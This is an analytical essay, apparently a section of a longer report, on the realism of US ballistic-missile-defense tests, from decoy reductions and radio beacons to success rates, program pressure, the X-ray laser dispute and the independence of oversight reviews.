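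A test of a ship-based interceptor on 25 January 2002 was misleading only in how Raytheon described it. The interceptor hit its target, but the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *An Analysis of the Aegis-LEAP Interceptor for Navy Theater-Wide* (2002) that the target was considerably larger than the warhead of a North Korean Nodong missile, so the ship's radar could track it from farther away and the kill vehicle had more to hit. The kill vehicle apparently struck the target's booster and would not have destroyed a warhead. The group thought such a large target might be appropriate at that early stage, but it objected to a Raytheon press release saying the test had "demonstrated the capability to provide the country with Sea-based Missile Defense". The Pentagon had made no public claim of that kind.

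### From nine objects to two

The two sensor flights, Boeing's in June 1997 and Raytheon's in January 1998, carried the same nine objects. The program meant to use them again in the first two intercept tests. GAO's 2002 audit lists what it planned and what it flew, along with a compromise that Boeing and TRW proposed:

| Object | Sensor flights and original plan | Boeing and TRW's proposal | Flown in the first three intercept tests |
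|---|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium balloons | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Small balloons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium light replicas | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Small light replica | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 2 |

These totals leave out the launch stage that released the objects.

Program officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an independent panel led by Larry Welch, a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff. In February 1998 the panel reported that several US programs had tried to destroy missiles by collision and had failed many times. It advised them to hit simple targets reliably before trying to hit one accompanied by decoys. It repeated this advice in November 1999, a month after the first intercept test. The director of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization later told Congress that the panel had wanted no decoys in the first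 tests, and that the organization had kept one so that the kill vehicle would have to make a limited choice.

Raytheon, which built the kill vehicle flown in these tests, wanted to keep all nine objects. It was confident that the vehicle could find the warhead among them, and it thought changing the set would be riskier because the software would have to change too. A high-ranking program official also objected to the cut, arguing that the system needed a more complete test. Another official supported the cut, partly because the office was not then worried about telling warheads from decoys. That official expected "nations of concern" to build only simple targets and thought major nuclear powers were more likely to use decoys. The 1999 intelligence judgment about balloon decoys was less reassuring.

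Boeing and TRW made their proposal in a December 1997 study. They were concerned that some decoys were not part of the threat the system had to meet first, and that some objects might not deploy properly. The medium balloons had been in storage for some time and had deployed badly in the 1997 flight and in other tests. The medium replicas were the objects most prone to deploy incorrectly, and the small replica had moved unexpectedly in 1997. Using more objects also increased the chance that one would not match its expected appearance in the software.

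This explanation was frank and the difficulty was real, but an enemy's decoys can also inflate badly or tumble. The program removed the objects most likely to malfunction, which made the flights a cleaner test of steering but a less realistic test of discrimination.

The Welch panel's advice was still sensible. Suppose a kill vehicle picks the right object 60 percent of the time and hits it in 50 percent of those cases. It would destroy the warhead in 30 percent of flights. If the choice were so easy that the vehicle always got it right, it would succeed in 50 percent of flights, and engineers would have more hits to study for the same money. The test results also supported the panel. GAO noted in a 2004 review of the test program that two of the first three attempts failed even with a single decoy.

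A working defense has to choose an object and hit it within about a minute. The sensor flights had included many decoys but no steering, and when the intercept tests added steering, they used hardly any decoys. None of the first three intercept tests showed whether the kill vehicle could both choose an object and hit it when the choice was hard.

The panel seems to have understood this limit. In its November 1999 update, it recommended treating the government's review planned for June 2000 as a decision about "feasibility", not "readiness", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the "Welch Report"*. An easy test can help show that something is feasible, but readiness depends on the conditions of an attack.

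### Whether the cut hid a weakness

Postol had a different explanation for the missing decoys. He argued that the mock warhead, seen from the nose, presents about the same area as one of the small balloons, which were 0.6 meters across, so the kill vehicle might be unable to tell them apart. The large balloon was 2.2 meters across and presents (2.2/0.6)², or about 13, times the area of a small one. If the two balloons had the same coating and temperature, the large one would also be about 13 times as bright. Postol inferred that officials had learned of the problem from the 1997 flight and removed the small balloons to avoid it.

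Postol's geometry is sound, but the evidence for the motive is weak. Boeing and TRW knew the 1997 results better than anyone, and their study recommended keeping both small balloons. Raytheon, whose sensor had observed the same set of objects in January 1998, wanted to fly all of it. The Welch panel based its advice on failed collisions in several programs. Postol also listed the January 1998 flight among those with fewer objects, but GAO's figures show it carried all nine.

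The program was also fairly open about the change. Its director discussed the single decoy in public testimony, whereas in 1984 the Defense Department had not told Congress that it had brightened the target. Some officials may well have been relieved to avoid an embarrassing failure, and Boeing and TRW said plainly that they wanted to reduce risk, but that does not show that anyone cut the decoys to hide a known defect. The better criticism is that the cut, intentionally or not, removed the objects most likely to reveal a defect.

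### What a success with one decoy can show

A kill vehicle that chose at random would have a one in two chance of picking the warhead from two objects, and a one in nine chance from nine. If the launch stage were counted as an additional object, the chances would be one in three and one in ten.

To see how much this matters, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the software is good, meaning that it picks the warhead 90 percent of the time, or that it only guesses. After one correct choice between two objects, the probability that the software is good rises from 50 percent to

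0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64 percent.

After one correct choice among nine, it rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 1/9) ≈ 89 percent.

Three correct choices in a row between the warhead and one balloon would raise the probability that the interceptor can tell warheads from decoys to only about 85 percent. In this example, a single success against the full set of decoys would be better evidence of discrimination than those three.

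Even this comparison overstates the value of the simple test, because bad software can still do better than guessing. Suppose the alternative to good software is a crude rule that rejects the brightest object and chooses at random among the rest. If the large balloon is always the brightest, the rule is right every time with two objects, so a success slightly favors it over the good software, which can fail. With nine objects, the crude rule is right only one time in eight, and one success makes the good software about 88 percent likely.

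Later tests had the same problem. The American Physical Society panel reports that when the program did include decoys, it made them much brighter or much dimmer than the mock warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. A gap that wide can hide errors in the reference data. Suppose the reference data list a brightness of 10 for the warhead and 100 for the decoy, but the warhead measures 20. The software still picks the right object, because 20 is much closer to 10 than to 100. If the decoy's brightness were 25, the same error would make the software mistake the warhead for the decoy.

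A success under these conditions is evidence that the kill vehicle can detect a target, follow simple instructions about which one to hit, and collide with it. It is poor evidence that the kill vehicle could pick out a warhead that the enemy has made to look like its decoys.

### Beacons, scripts and sunlight

The number of decoys was only one of the tests' artificial conditions. In August 2000 Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed the program before the decision on whether to deploy it. His office judged weapon tests independently of the programs that ran them. He concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. Boese writes in *Congress Releases Pentagon Report Criticizing Clinton NMD* that Congress released Coyle's report the following June. It contained 50 recommendations, and GAO later followed up on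 each.

Coyle considered a radio beacon on the mock warhead the most artificial element of the tests. The beacon replied to signals from a radar in Hawaii, which let the radar track the warhead accurately. The program used this radar in place of the midcourse tracking radar that a real defense would need. The beacon's role therefore differed from that of the beacon alleged in 1993 to have been used in the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which an anonymous scientist said that the interceptor itself carried a receiver.

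A beacon used only for tracking can still make an interception much easier. According to the American Physical Society panel, the kill vehicle can first see the objects about a minute before impact. At a closing speed of 10 kilometers per second, they are then 600 kilometers away. At that distance, a sensor with the one-degree field of view that Wright and Gronlund assumed covers an area about 10 kilometers across. If the tracking is off by one kilometer, the warhead appears near the middle of the image. If it is off by ten, the warhead is outside the image and the sensor has to search for it. Even if the sensor finds it at once, the kill vehicle needs ten times as much sideways acceleration to correct the larger error. These tracking errors are invented, but they show why a hit may depend on earlier help even when the kill vehicle steers itself at the end.

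Officials had a reasonable excuse for using the beacon, because the test range had no other way to track the target accurately enough. The program planned to stop relying on the beacon for this purpose in the summer of 2004, when it expected to use an upgraded warning radar in California or a ship's radar instead.

The range also limited the tests. All the targets were launched from California and all the interceptors from Kwajalein, so interceptor flights were short and closing speeds were low. The interceptors also used a substitute booster. In its 2004 review, GAO reported that the program was adding launch sites and five new intercept areas, but would test only one of those areas by September 2004, when the system was due to begin operating.

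Coyle was also concerned that the testers knew every physical property of the targets with unrealistic accuracy. He recommended "pop quiz" flights, in which the defense would not know exactly what objects to expect. He also recommended flying countermeasures built by a military team of young scientists, engineers and officers. The team had no special training in missile defense and could use only published information and commercially available parts, much as engineers in a new missile power might.

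The Missile Defense Agency adopted some of this advice. It planned surprise elements for flights that tested radars and paid for more research on discrimination. But GAO found that the agency had not scheduled a surprise test for the kill vehicle, did not intend to run unrehearsed intercept tests, and had not planned any intercept test through fiscal year 2007 with the simple but more challenging countermeasures that Coyle had in mind. Agency officials said they were still analyzing those countermeasures and might add them later. They expected targets to become harder as the system proved it could handle easier ones.

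Lighting was another favorable condition, one an attacker could avoid by launching at a different time. Postol complained in 2000 that officials had chosen the time of day so that the sun was behind the kill vehicle and lit the targets from the front. This made both objects bright and the difference between them large. The program attempted a night interception in December 2002, but the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster, so engineers learned nothing about how it performed in the dark. The American Physical Society panel reported in 2025 that every successful test had taken place when the kill vehicle would see a brightly sunlit target against a dark background.

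### Fielding the system before the harder tests

An easy first test is easiest to defend if harder ones follow before anyone relies on the system. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the defense by 2004. At about the same time, the test program was shrinking, from 19 intercept tests planned through fiscal year 2005 when Coyle wrote his report to only 12 when GAO reviewed it in 2004. The Missile Defense Agency had completed eight of those 12, under largely the same conditions that Coyle had criticized.

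The Pentagon defended the decision in a June 2003 letter to GAO. It described a choice between waiting several years for more certainty, as Coyle preferred, and fielding a limited defense early while improving it. It acknowledged that the first version would have "only modest ability to discriminate relatively simple decoys", but argued that later layers of the defense would destroy missiles before they could release decoys. GAO replied that nobody had yet demonstrated the value of those layers.

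This is a defensible argument for taking a risk, and the Pentagon stated the weakness openly. Some of the system's supporters were less careful. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment*, they argued after a successful interception in July 2001 that the technology was ready to deploy. The group agreed that the tests had demonstrated high-speed collisions and allowed that their limits might be appropriate for a young program, but said the conditions had not been realistic enough to support a decision to deploy.

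### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The American Physical Society panel counts 11 hits in 20 intercept tests since 1999, a success rate of 55 percent. The program has used several kill vehicles with different records, but if all 20 tests had been repeated trials of one unchanging system, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 32 to 77 percent. That interval accounts only for the small number of tests. Another 100 sunlit flights with easy decoys would narrow it without showing how the system performs against harder decoys.

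By 2021 the Missile Defense Agency was reporting a higher success rate of 82 percent, or 92 successes in 112 attempts, across all its programs since 2001. It said that testing had given it confidence in its defenses against short-, medium- and long-range missiles (Missile Defense Agency). Most of the attempts involved other systems, which mainly face shorter-range missiles, so the lower figure is a better measure of how well the United States can stop a long-range missile.

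The most important step toward realism came in May 2017, when the ground-based system first intercepted a target in the class of an intercontinental missile. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called the test realistic and said it replicated a threat that worried the agency. But according to the American Physical Society panel, only two of the 20 tests have used targets of that range, and the Pentagon has consistently rated the tests low in operational realism.

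The panel found that no test through 2021 had included complex countermeasures, which the Pentagon defines as penetration aids combined with motion of the target. The public does not know whether any test has included a tumbling warhead. The system has not been tested against several missiles at once, and the agency has only once fired two interceptors at one target.

The most recent intercept test took place on 11 December 2023, when an interceptor launched from California hit an intermediate-range missile dropped from an aircraft. Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors, called it the program's final scheduled flight test. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its fiscal year 2024 chapter on missile defense, reports that the test demonstrated an upgraded interceptor that can use either two or three rocket stages, which gives it more choice about where to meet a target. That flexibility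 is useful, but the test provided little evidence about whether the system can tell warheads from decoys.

With a success rate of 55 percent, the military would rely on firing several interceptors. If each had an independent 55 percent chance, four would have a combined chance of

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96 percent.

But interceptors do not fail independently if they all mistake the same decoy for the warhead. If there is a 50 percent chance that all four choose the wrong object, the combined chance of an intercept drops to about 48 percent. The defense could instead fire at every object. The American Physical Society panel expects the defense to use four or five interceptors for each object it cannot rule out. Against the nine objects of the 1997 flight, that would take 36 to 45 interceptors, and the United States has 44.

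### Realism in the latest assessments

In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, published in March 2026 for fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) repeats its finding that the ground-based system has demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all the supporting sensors are available. The chapter also says that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all included too little variety in countermeasures, debris and the number of attacking missiles. It adds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight to demonstrate a specific new capability "rather than for operational realism". The office has made this criticism since fiscal year 2022.

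The two findings are consistent if readers keep the qualifiers "small number" and "simple" in the first. Leaving them out and saying only that the system works would repeat the mistake in Raytheon's 2002 press release.

Simulations are meant to fill the gaps between flights, but in 2024 the office judged them inadequate for assessing how the whole defense would perform in combat (DOT&E). Independent reviewers had approved more than 90 percent of the models of the defense's own components used in ground tests, but not the newer models of enemy missiles or of the debris left by an interception. To check the debris models, the agency would have to hit targets with realistic payloads. The agency had been developing a detailed simulation of the entire defense, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the defense's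 effectiveness without one.

The agency is still improving its sensors. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile for the first time and passed the data to the ground-based system. The Missile Defense Agency's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* states that the system then simulated an interception. The test's basic design resembles that of the 1997 sensor flight, because engineers can learn a lot about the sensor but nothing about whether a kill vehicle would have hit the target.

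Other US defenses engaged Iranian missiles in 2024 and 2025, which provided unscripted data from combat. The testing office says analyzing these events has helped the agency improve software and identify features to add to its tests. But the ground-based system has never fired at a real attack, so engineers have no combat data to fill the gaps in its record.

More demanding tests will need equipment that the agency does not yet have. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flights. The agency has since obtained the money to replace one flight-test support ship and part of the money to replace a second, but it does not expect the replacements to be fully ready until fiscal years 2030 and 2031. It is also moving toward more frequent tests, which would help most if it varied the targets. DOT&E recommends targets with adjustable characteristics,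 so that engineers can explore many possible threats instead of repeating one.

GAO found in 2024 that the agency was testing the next interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it. In August 2026, the interceptor was still awaiting a design review after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

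Golden Dome will incorporate several existing defenses, and the Missile Defense Agency is responsible for testing how they work together. In April, official testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the current homeland defense as limited and losing effectiveness against more advanced threats. By August, Golden Dome had held its first large tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said officials had designed them to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. Starting with software and links is reasonable, for much the same reason that the Welch panel wanted simple targets in 1998. Because Gibson described the purpose narrowly, it is harder for others to cite these tests as evidence that Golden Dome can pick out a disguised warhead.

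## Program pressure compared with fraud, error and enemy tampering

The same wrong number can get into a program's records in different ways. Suppose a file gives a warhead's brightness as 20 when it was really 10. An engineer may have typed 20 knowing it was 10. Officials may have published 20 to worry a foreign government, and an analyst on their own side may then have copied it into the file. An engineer may have had two defensible calibrations, one giving 10 and the other 20, and picked the one that made the sensor look good. Someone may have misread a dial, or a foreign agent may have altered the file.

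Anyone who later relies on the file will be misled to the same degree in all five cases. The remedies differ, though, and so does the evidence an investigator would need:

| Explanation | What happens | What the records would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing fraud | Someone reports what they know to be false | That the person knew better at the time, for example from a private memo that contradicts the claim |
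| Deception of a foreign power that also misleads one's own side | Officials create false information for an adversary, and colleagues or Congress rely on it | A plan with a foreign audience, and no private correction at home |
| Choices biased by incentives | People make judgment calls that are defensible one at a time but lean toward the result they need | A lean in one direction over many calls, which grows when more depends on the result |
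| Honest error | Someone makes a mistake they would have made with nothing at stake | A specific cause, and a prompt correction whichever side the mistake had helped |
| Enemy tampering | An adversary alters the data, the instruments or the target | That the adversary had access, and some trace of the change |

These explanations can combine. An honest mistake may survive because nobody wants to look for it. Program pressure is the incentive to produce good-looking results, which comes from funding, schedules, competition and reputation. It mostly biases people's choices, but it can also give people a motive for fraud.

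### The pressures on record

After the first three flights of the Homing Overlay Experiment missed, success in the fourth became crucial to continued funding, Stars and Stripes reported. Money may already have been tight. Robert Bowman, a former director of advanced space programs for the Air Force, argued that the new Strategic Defense Initiative had diverted funds meant for the experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* (1985). The experiment began as an Army project to defend missile silos, but the initiative later presented the experiment's success as its own.

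The 1997 sensor flight took place while companies were competing to supply a kill vehicle. According to GAO, three companies had begun developing kill vehicles in 1990, and the Defense Department planned to use the best vehicle in a later program. It dropped Martin Marietta in 1994, which left the teams that became Boeing and Raytheon. Officials said they would not award a contract on the basis of the sensor flights, but each company still had reason to want a good flight.

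The whole program was also working toward a deployment decision in 2000. Under the original plan, called "3+3", it had six years to develop and deploy a national missile defense. GAO noted that this was about half the time allotted to the only comparable American system and allowed only limited testing.

In February 1998 a panel led by the retired general Larry Welch called the result of program pressure a "rush to failure", according to *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* (Cerniello 1998). The panel blamed the "perceived urgency of the need for these systems" for risks that had led to failed tests and eventually to delay. But according to passages quoted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, it also blamed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the purpose of developmental testing", which is closer to honest error than to pressure.

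In January 1999, the Pentagon moved the deployment goal from 2003 to 2005. When the panel reviewed the program again that November, delays were already squeezing the new schedule. Its *National Missile Defense Review Committee Report*, which the Arms Control Association published in full, warned that strong management would be needed to keep performance requirements from being "sacrificed to the calendar". The program needed two successful intercepts before the review planned for June 2000. The panel thought the government and its lead contractor were "more optimistic than warranted" about hitting warheads in space.

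The panel also described how haste affected production. Raytheon had no spare kill vehicles, and the first one it built was apparently the one that would fly. When a motion-sensing unit failed in the vehicle for the first intercept test, engineers replaced it with the unit from the vehicle meant for the second test.

Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, rejected the panel's diagnosis. In *The ABM Treaty*, Spring (1998) called the charge of undue political pressure unfounded and said the urgency came from the threat of missile attack. The panel partly agreed, writing that national leaders had knowingly accepted a high-risk schedule because of the threat. They disagreed over whether the urgency was justified, but engineers faced the same deadline in either case.

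### Sorting the missile cases

The 1983 plan to make near misses look like hits is the only clear case of a deception aimed at a foreign audience, and the Defense Department never told Congress about it. The plan was in place for the first flight, before the interceptor had missed anything, so fear after repeated failure cannot explain it.

Pressure is a better explanation for the brighter target on the fourth flight, but the evidence is limited. Three misses had increased the pressure on the program, and they had also given engineers honest reasons to doubt the sensor. Either could explain why officials would brighten the target. A memo explaining why the department kept quiet about the change would help to choose between them, but GAO's summary of its audit gives no reason for the silence.

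A charge of fraud over the 1997 flight would need proof that analysts knew their reported result was false, and no reviewer has produced that proof. At least one mistake, the wrongly scaled ellipses, looks like an honest error, because it had a specific cause and did not affect the ranking. The contractors' vague and incomplete early reports are harder to excuse.

The timing of Boeing and TRW's disclosures fits an explanation based on incentives fairly well. In August 1997 they were reporting to a customer that was comparing two companies. By December they were preparing Boeing's own vehicle for an intercept test, in which an uncorrected weakness could have made it hit a decoy, and they then reported on briefing charts that a decoy had risen in the ranking. A team set on hiding the problem probably would not have done so.

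The delay may be innocent if the analysis took until December. But project officials told GAO that the contractors described all the problems orally in late August. If so, the contractors knew about the decoy's rise for more than three months before they put it in writing. If the contractors didn't mention the rise in August, the government probably didn't know about it then. Dated working papers showing when an analyst first saw the rise would do much to show whether the delay was innocent.

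None of the main accusers in either dispute alleged enemy tampering, and it was not among the five questions GAO set out to answer about the 1997 flight. Reviewers can't rule out tampering because they weren't looking for it. But the known distortions all have known American sources, so enemy tampering isn't needed to explain them.

### The X-ray laser's brightness

A different part of the Strategic Defense Initiative shows how an instrument error and a sales campaign can reinforce each other. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, worked on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Thin rods would emit X-ray beams toward enemy missiles in the instant before the bomb destroyed the device. Livermore tested the idea underground in Nevada.

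Brightness was difficult to measure because the pulse was strong enough to affect the instrument itself. Reflectors in the instrument reportedly contained oxygen, which glowed when heated, and the detectors counted this glow as part of the beam. If the beam supplied 10 units of light and the glow another 15, the laser would seem two and a half times as bright as it was. (These numbers are invented, because the real ones were secret.)

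In late 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that experts at Livermore and another weapons laboratory blamed a design error for false readings. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test until the problem was fixed. The Pentagon refused, saying there was "no reason to postpone" (Los Angeles Times, *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*). That test, on 28 December 1985, showed that the beam was dimmer than scientists had thought (Hecht, *The History of the X-ray Laser*, 2008).

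GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) supported the Pentagon on the delay. It also found no "design flaw", for reasons GAO could not explain in an unclassified report. But it confirmed that power calculations from past tests had been inaccurate and that Livermore had rearranged some of its equipment as a result, so the critics were right about the readings. GAO also interviewed the scientists named in the original newspaper article, and none questioned that the device had produced laser light.

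Meanwhile, Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, was promoting the laser in Washington. In December 1984 he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) notes that this version of the laser had never undergone a nuclear test. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA, using energy and efficiency figures from the readings that Livermore later found to be wrong.

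Wood's figures mostly meet the standard for honest error. The program's leader at the time told GAO that Livermore had believed them. Livermore gave the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers revised results in July 1985, a month after presenting the original ones, and the briefing was changed that summer. Proving fraud would require showing that Wood knew the readings were inflated. A Livermore scientist had reportedly warned in a memo that the instrument could produce false signals, but people can discount a warning, so the memo does not prove that Wood knew.

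Optimistic written claims reached Washington more easily than corrections, which were often made only in conversation. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the program, drafted letters to correct two of Teller's. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them, and he did not. Woodruff instead gave his views to Nitze in person, but he could not get a meeting with the CIA director.

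Woodruff later filed a grievance accusing Teller and Wood of making "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money. A spokesman for the University of California, which ran the laboratory, relayed an official's view that the dispute was "a valid difference of opinion" and said that the Energy Department had found the allegations invalid. The department's two investigators, who had both led weapons laboratories, agreed that Teller and Wood were optimistic but concluded that the two men had spoken as individual scientists. One investigator reported that the officials who heard them did not feel misled.

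GAO also found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, had resembled most of the statements he objected to. Woodruff had wanted to correct Teller's claim that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. Weeks later, he wrote that two of the three were in "excellent quantitative agreement". GAO could find no accepted threshold for calling agreement "quantitative", so the word was about as hard to check as "excellent" would be in 1997.

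This makes it harder to blame the exaggeration on two dishonest men, but it doesn't show that the statements were accurate. GAO judged them against Livermore's official position without checking whether that position was right. If the whole laboratory wanted the money, its official position may have been slanted too. A congressman demanded that GAO retract the report as biased, and GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

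Hecht suggests Teller and Wood may have misunderstood the engineering, wanted glory, grown too attached to the idea, or tried to fool the Soviets. He suspects all of these played a part and doubts anyone will ever know how much each mattered.

### The objection that pressure explains too much

Nearly every large weapons program has a deadline, a budget to defend and rivals for its funding. Because these pressures are so common, finding them in a program with bad data does little to explain why the data are bad.

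Suppose 20 of 100 programs distort their data, and 95 percent of programs are under pressure whether they distort data or not. Then 19 of the 20 programs that distort data are under pressure, and so are 76 of the 80 that don't. The chance that a program under pressure distorts its data is therefore 19 in 95, or 20 percent, the same as for all programs.

In February 2000 Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, criticized the missile-defense program for following a schedule instead of waiting for results. According to the Arms Control Association, he said such pressure had historically had "a negative effect on virtually every troubled DoD development program". Coyle knew these programs well and may have been right, but his claim covers only troubled programs, so we can't tell from it how many others met similar deadlines without trouble.

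The missile cases also include behavior that pressure does not predict. Boeing and Raytheon were in the same contest, yet Boeing wanted fewer decoys in the first intercept tests and Raytheon wanted to keep them all. Even the Welch panel, the program's best-known critic of haste, favored removing decoys. When the program badly needed two hits before the 2000 review, it missed in two of its first three attempts and reported both misses.

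Answering the objection requires showing that errors favor the program more often than chance would explain. Pressure can produce this bias even if nobody lies. A team might make 20 honest mistakes, 10 that make its system look better and 10 that make it look worse. Because bad results worry the team, it checks them carefully and catches nine of the mistakes behind them. It checks good results less carefully and catches only three. Seven of the eight remaining mistakes make the system look better.

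The 1997 record only partly shows this lean. TRW's gap-filling module made its matches look worse, and the contractors reported the sensor's many false alarms, so some technical faults favored the contractors and others did not. The choices about wording, which seconds to analyze and what to put in the first reports mostly favored them. Biased reporting would produce this pattern, but the choices are few and the same people made several of them, so they are weak statistical evidence. The public record is also skewed toward errors that favor companies, because companies don't get sued for understating their own products' performance.

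A comparison with programs under less pressure would be more convincing. One possible candidate is Livermore's free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through magnets. It had the same laboratory, sponsor and secrecy as the X-ray laser, but the Los Angeles Times reported that its research was widely praised as free of political overtones. Wood, who was not on the team, was the source of inflated figures about it in a newspaper, and a physicist on the team complained to Batzel.

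This is consistent with promotion having corrupted the X-ray laser's claims. It is equally consistent with Wood having been unusually optimistic, since he was the source of exaggerated figures in both cases. Distinguishing these explanations would require data from many programs and a measure that does not depend on anyone's motives. For example, an auditor could compare the detection ranges that programs reported before a funding decision with those that outsiders later measured, and do the same for programs with no decision pending. If the first group overstated its ranges and the second erred in both directions, that would support pressure as an explanation.

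## Who exposed the problems and what limited them

Anonymous former officials exposed the 1984 affair, and auditors resolved most of it within a year. The 1997 dispute began with a named engineer and went through about ten inquiries over more than a decade, but none settled whether TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead. One reason is that most of the people with full access to the data worked for the missile program or depended on it for money, and people independent of it usually saw only part of the record.

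### From a newspaper story to an audit

Congress could not have caught the 1984 problems through ordinary oversight because the Defense Department had not told it about the deception plan or the brighter target. Both stayed hidden until four former Reagan officials spoke to The New York Times in 1993. Defense Secretary Aspin, who ordered the first inquiry, served a new president from the other party and had no obvious reason to protect the accused officials. But he ran the department that had conducted the test. The audit Senator Pryor requested was more independent because it was done by GAO, which works for Congress.

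The auditors could study analyses of the flight data and settle their main questions, such as whether the interceptor carried a receiver for the beacon. They rejected the sources' story about the beacon but confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive Moscow. Congress might never have learned about the brighter target if it had waited for a fully accurate accusation.

The audit's main weakness was that it came ten years after the flight, when the money that members of Congress were worried about was already spent.

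### Schwartz's warning and lawsuit

TRW hired Nira Schwartz as a senior engineer in September 1995. She helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter, the proposed addition to the discrimination software. According to GAO, she told the company in February 1996 that the filter could not extract the key features of various objects an enemy might release. She demanded that TRW inform the Defense Department and Rockwell, the prime contractor (Boeing acquired part of Rockwell that December). TRW fired her in March 1996, and she sued in April.

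Schwartz had worked on the software, so she knew things that outside critics didn't. She also had a grievance against TRW, and under the False Claims Act she would have shared in any money the government recovered. The law offers this reward because insiders risk their jobs by speaking up, but the reward also makes it easy for a company to question their motives.

Her original complaint was about the filter, which TRW dropped before the June 1997 flight. According to Walker, the head of GAO, her first amendment to the complaint came in April 1997 and her second in April 1999. By those dates, her charges about the flight entered the lawsuit only in 1999. She had by then been helping government investigators for years, and the Justice Department had already decided not to join the lawsuit.

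### "Insight" instead of oversight

The project office that managed Boeing's contract was in the best position to catch a faulty analysis early. GAO found that the office relied on an on-site engineer and on Nichols Research, which attended technical meetings, assessed test reports and sometimes evaluated the contractors' technologies. Project officials said they relied more on "insight" into the contractors' work than on oversight of it.

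The government had a legitimate reason to keep its distance from Boeing and Raytheon. They were competing for the same contract, and helping one too much would have been unfair to the other. But the competition also rewarded good-looking results, so it weakened the government's check on the contractors while making that check more necessary.

The office left supervising TRW mainly to Boeing. Boeing's kill vehicle depended on TRW's software, so a finding that the software had failed would have hurt Boeing's own bid.

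### Investigators who needed technical help

The Justice Department had to decide whether to take over Schwartz's lawsuit, so it asked the Defense Criminal Investigative Service to examine her claims. The service is part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, so it did not answer to the missile program. Its investigation ran from June 1996 to August 1999.

The principal investigators at the service and the Justice Department were lawyers. Godfrey reports that they relied heavily on Schwartz for technical advice and got some help from another TRW scientist and an Army scientist. Godfrey criticized the service's investigator for depending on someone with a strong interest in the outcome, and recommended that such investigators get expert help from people with no stake in the case.

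The investigation led to both technical reviews of the software, and investigators' questions helped prompt the contractors to disclose in April 1998 that they had left out most of the signals. The service closed the case without criminal charges, although its lead investigator still believed the contractor had misrepresented what its software could do.

The service also recommended a second independent panel to review eleven detailed reports by Schwartz and two other engineers and check apparent contradictions in the first panel's findings. But the recommendation was only advisory, and the director of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization declined to act on it. He replied that others had studied the matter enough and that nobody should have expected preliminary software to solve the whole problem. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the software was imperfect, but it doesn't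 address the charge that the contractors had described its performance inaccurately.

### Two reviews by insiders

Nichols did the first review while working as a support contractor for the project office. According to Walker, the investigator told GAO that he had no specific evidence of bias at Nichols but believed that no support contractor could be fully independent of the government that paid it. Nichols was also supposed to help monitor Boeing, so a finding that Boeing and TRW had misled the government might have suggested that Nichols had failed to notice. However, Nichols did report faults in the software, which counts against the idea that it simply protected the contractors.

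Because of the investigator's doubts, the program office asked for another review from the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group that the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers had set up in 1988. For the review, the team's director chose two scientists from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore and one from the Aerospace Corporation. All three institutions are federally funded research centers. Regulations require such centers to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, and program officials relied on those rules to ensure that the review would be independent.

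Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the team's members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program, and that a panel on a disputed subject should include both supporters and critics. The official who had requested the review said he could have appointed such a panel, but he wanted people who already understood how to tell warheads from decoys. He also wanted the review finished in a month or two, but it took about eight months.

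Missile-defense experts with no ties to the field are hard to find. Norman Augustine, a retired industry executive who advised Godfrey's later investigation, said he had worked with several of the organizations involved, and he thought the same was likely true of anyone who knew such a narrow field with only one customer. A panel that included critics would still have had such ties, but a critic could have objected, before the work began, to using the contractors' inputs.

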